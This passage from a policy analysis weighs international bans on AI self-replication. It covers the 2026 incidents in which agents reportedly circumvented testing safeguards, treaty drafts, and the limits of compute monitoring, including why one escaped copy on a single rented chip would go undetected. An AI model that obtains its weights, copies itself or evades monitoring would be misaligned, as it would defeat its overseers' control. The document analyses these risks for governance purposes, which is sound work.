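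Acting outside a test is only one step towards replication. An agent would also have to get hold of its own weights, run them somewhere else and keep running after being discovered. Developers guard the weights of their strongest models, which makes this harder. Anyone can download the weights of published models, so for them the main limits are the agent's skill and its access to computers.

### How the incidents changed the politics

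The July incidents came to the attention of heads of government within two months. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), whose opening lines refer to "capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards". The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the appeal, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They wanted mandatory tests for the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body.

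Two days later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed incidents, asked the UN to regulate their industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Jamaica Gleaner, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

Campaigners for AI limits could now point to real events, something supporters of the laser ban mostly could not do. But the incidents do not explain all of the attention to AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's main week in 2026, up from three in 2017, and most of what changed in those nine years had nothing to do with escaped agents.

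### What governments have done since the Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign held six workshops in five countries in its first six months. Its organisers report that every workshop identified the same six areas of risk, including loss of control over AI systems. They had hoped that governments would endorse some red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and start treaty negotiations by the end of the year.

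Governments are well behind that schedule. On 23 November, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he gave states a year to develop it, a deadline eleven months after the campaign's. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

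Companies have promised more than governments have, but only voluntarily. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA thought the text was too weak to be effective. Several leading developers then agreed to ten principles of responsible development, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

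A shutdown mechanism is useful against replication only if it works before an AI system copies itself to someone else's computers, because a company can switch off only its own.

### Bans on uses and bans on capabilities

An international ban is easier to write when national laws already contain something similar, as they did for cloning. Schwab and colleagues looked for laws resembling the proposed ban on autonomous replication in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, India, Japan and Brazil. They left out all rules on defence and national security, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models. Their data run to 30 July 2026.

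They found 127 prohibitions and sorted them by what each one forbids.

| What the rule forbids | Number | Share in binding law |
|---|---|---|
| A use, such as scraping facial images to identify people | 90 | About half |
| A capability, meaning something a system is able to do | 24 | About a fifth |
| An outcome, meaning a harmful result | 13 | Not given separately |

These shares imply about 45 binding bans on uses and only about five on capabilities, whereas the debate about red lines is largely about capabilities. No prohibition in the study sets a measurable capability threshold, and 56 per cent contain nothing about how to detect a breach.

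The bans on release and training would be capability bans, so they have few national laws to build on. The ban on copying would be closer to an outcome ban. The study describes four different approaches to loss of control. Ethics documents for developers in the United Arab Emirates state that systems must not harm or deceive people on their own. India's guidelines require a person to approve critical actions. The EU's voluntary code for developers commits them not to proceed in some circumstances. An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales explicitly mentions limits on self-replication, but it applies to the state's own agencies, not the companies that build the models.

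Schwab and colleagues conclude that existing national rules mostly could not form the basis of a treaty on red lines. That result is inconvenient for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that The Future Society, the employer of one of the five authors, helps run. The paper also explains why the difference between banning a capability and banning a use matters in practice. Evaluators can test a capability before a company releases a system, but officials can act against a forbidden use only after it has happened.

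### The seven factors applied

The scores below are forecasts, on the same scale as the earlier grids.

| Factor | Ban on copying | Ban on release | Ban on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small loss | High | Medium | Low |
| 2. Harm from those who keep it | High | High | Medium |
| 3. Rewards or penalties | Low | Low | Low |
| 4. Clear line | Medium | Low | Low |
| 5. Visible breaches | Low | Medium | Low |
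| 6. Support from capable states | Low | Low | Low |
| 7. Stigma | Medium | Low | Low |

No state gains from copies that nobody controls, so states would give up almost nothing by banning AI systems from copying themselves without permission. An intelligence service could still deliberately launch a self-spreading agent, because it would have given its permission. States would give up much more by banning the training of systems that can replicate. An agent that can manage a company's servers, install software and recover from faults has many of the skills that replication requires, and businesses pay for those skills. States might give up less by banning the release of such systems, if companies could comply by adding strong safeguards, though developers that publish their weights could not rely on safeguards.

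States have good reason to want others to join the ban on autonomous replication, since a system that escapes in one country can run in any other. They had the same kind of reason to want others to join the ban on CFCs. Concern about other countries can also work against a ban on training, because a government that fears a rival's models has a reason to keep building its own.

Today, states would get no reward for joining a ban, and nobody would penalise them for staying out. Incentives could be easier to create than for drones, whose parts are on sale everywhere, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. The countries that host those companies could deny chips to states outside a treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol's members cut off trade in CFCs with non-members. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared pools of chips for poorer countries, according to Xinhua. Nobody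 has linked that proposal to a ban, but it could give poorer countries a reason to join, as the Multilateral Fund did for CFCs.

A rule against letting a system copy itself without permission is simple, but permission can be vague. An engineer who tells an agent to keep a service running may never have considered whether it may start a second copy of itself. "Able to replicate" is much harder to define, because ability depends on a system's tools, the defences it meets and how hard the testers try. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) names self-replication as a capability that a treaty might restrict directly. He thinks this could be better than limiting computing power because it would target the danger itself, but he notes that nobody has a definition that would hold up against developers trying to get round it.

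Breaches of the ban on autonomous replication would be very hard to detect. A copy of a model crosses a border like any other file, and once it runs on rented computers it looks much like a paying customer's software. The ban that applies to released systems scores higher because outsiders can at least test a system after its release.

Neither the United States nor China has proposed any of the three bans, although the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* note that President Trump and President Xi discussed the need for AI guardrails in 2026. Support for the ban on AI systems copying themselves could rise quickly, since no government has a reason to defend uncontrolled copying. Stories about runaway machines also give such copying some stigma. Capable agents, by contrast, carry little stigma, and companies compete to sell them.

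Almost every government could probably accept a ban on autonomous replication, because capable states would lose little by it. Bans on release or training would probably meet the same resistance as bans on genetically modified crops. But a ban on replication might not be very effective. Cloning bans work partly because a doctor must decide to break them and the threat of prison deters doctors, whereas an AI system could copy itself without anyone intending it. Penalties can make developers more careful, but they cannot make up for a developer's failure to understand its own system.

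A government that found an unauthorised copy on its territory would probably want help, which makes reporting more promising than inspection. In Barbados, Guterres asked states to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Schwab and colleagues found that, in the jurisdictions they studied, no developer outside the EU had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. Their survey did not count rules on near misses.

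### What monitoring computing power can see

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI treaty rely on the specialised chips that developers use to train models. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a large training run is visible because it needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a cooled building. Inspectors could compare records of chip use with lists of who owns the chips, and future chips might prove how their owners had used them without revealing what the model had learned.

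Replication needs far less. Developers measure training in operations, the single sums that a chip performs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, manages roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. On one chip, training would take

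5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 160 years.

OpenAI would have needed more than 600 of these chips to train the model in three months, although it designed the model to run on one. Larger models need more chips to run, but the gap between training and running them is similar. A monitoring system that looks for huge clusters would miss a single chip in an ordinary data centre.

Monitoring could still limit how far a system spreads. Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, their proposed limit for training, but it could run 16 copies of gpt-oss-120B immediately. The rule would keep unmonitored copies on small clusters, but it would not reveal that one had escaped.

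The computing power used to train a model is also a poor long-term guide to its ability. Daley notes that developers can now improve a model's results without a new training run by letting it work longer on each problem. Better training methods also produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. If a treaty used computing power to decide which models might be able to replicate, its threshold would soon be out of date.

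### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

The transparency–security trade-off, in which inspectors learn secrets as they check compliance, also applies to AI data centres. The same building may be used to train a commercial model one month and analyse intelligence the next. Daley's main argument is that better monitoring can make this problem worse.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

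AI software now analyses monitoring data and can find more in it than earlier tools could. It might reveal a hidden training run, but it might also reveal a laboratory's schedule or how often a country's data centres break down. A government that fears exposing those details will hand over less data. Its rival then becomes less sure that the government is complying and asks for more access, and politicians who dislike the deal can cite the uncertainty as proof that nobody can verify it.

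Daley gives no formula, but a simple one makes the argument easier to test. The highest chance of detection that an inspected state will allow is

d × (L ÷ s)

- d is how much each unit of access adds to the chance of detecting a breach.
- s is how much each unit of access reveals about other secrets.
- L is the most that the state is willing to reveal.

Suppose that each unit of access adds 12 percentage points to the chance of detecting a breach, and that the state tolerates five units, which gives the rival a 60 per cent chance. Better software raises the gain to 18 points a unit but doubles what each unit reveals, so the state now allows only 2.5 units and the chance of detection falls to 45 per cent. A rival that needed a 50 per cent chance to sign would have signed before the software improved, but not after.

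The result depends on whether detection improves faster than spying. If chips could report their use without revealing anything else, detection would improve while spying stayed low, and better monitoring would help. Daley wants technical safeguards of this kind, which would let the inspected state check what inspectors had collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow monitoring tasks, but he considers such safeguards unproven against a rival government. He also assumes that Washington and Beijing both want a deal. A country that expected a lasting advantage from reaching the most powerful AI first would have no reason to accept monitoring.

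### The draft treaties

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published the fullest design in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. In July 2026, Finke assumed a similar limit on computing power and asked how such a treaty should end. Daley's proposal is much more modest because it sets no limits and requires only a warning.

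| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Daley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parties | A coalition led by the US and China | NATO members and China | The US and China |
| Rule on training | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval above 10²² | An upper limit on computing power | Governments declare large runs in advance |
| Other rules | Limits on research and on chips outside monitored sites | None added | Records of chip use |
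| How long it lasts | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | Five years, then a decision on how to go on | Not specified |

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid some of today's AI training. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times their limit. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system. They acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful technology, end the American lead, expose some secrets and create openings for authoritarian governments, and that the political will for it does not exist.

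Finke reviewed comparable arms control and environmental agreements and found that none states the conditions under which its purpose would be complete. Under his proposed treaty, a new organisation would spend five years working out the conditions under which governments could safely relax the limits. If the parties then rejected those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a data centre for the most advanced models, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

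A short term makes a treaty easier to sign but more likely to lapse, as the 1899 balloon declaration did. Finke also sees a danger that companies would use that time to prepare to race ahead when the limits ended. Scher and colleagues avoid a fixed deadline, but they ask governments to accept a restriction that could last for decades, and a single opponent could gain a great deal by breaking it.

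Neither design deals directly with replication. Both would slow the arrival of more capable systems, and Scher and colleagues' design would also limit the chips an escaped system could use. But existing agents would remain legal, and some of them acted outside their tests in 2026.

### The case against a treaty now

Some critics think governments would waste their time pursuing any binding treaty. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that no international agreement can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks countries without leading AI companies should instead regulate how people use AI models. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, argue that private firms hold the information governments would need, that rivalry between the great powers rules out binding promises, and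 that international bodies cannot enforce such promises. They expect serious cooperation only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can take on the work.

Others object to the timing. If negotiators set a definition of replication in 2027, developers might make it obsolete by 2029. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries can fill many gaps in their own laws before anyone agrees which capabilities to ban.

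Supporters of a treaty reply that waiting has risks too. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will become harder as chips spread and the supply chain becomes less concentrated. A replication treaty could start without the most powerful states, as the mine ban did, but without the United States and China it would leave out most of the companies whose systems might escape.

The critics' arguments are stronger against a ban on training than against a ban on copying. A training ban would require the two rivals to limit something both value and to trust a monitoring system that nobody has built. A copying ban would not require any government to give up something it wants. For that ban, Leicht's point about American sovereignty matters less than the lack of any way to detect a breach. Chatham House's prediction has already had a small test. Agents acted against real systems in 2026, and governments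 responded with appeals and a one-year target for a framework, but they have not begun to negotiate a ban.
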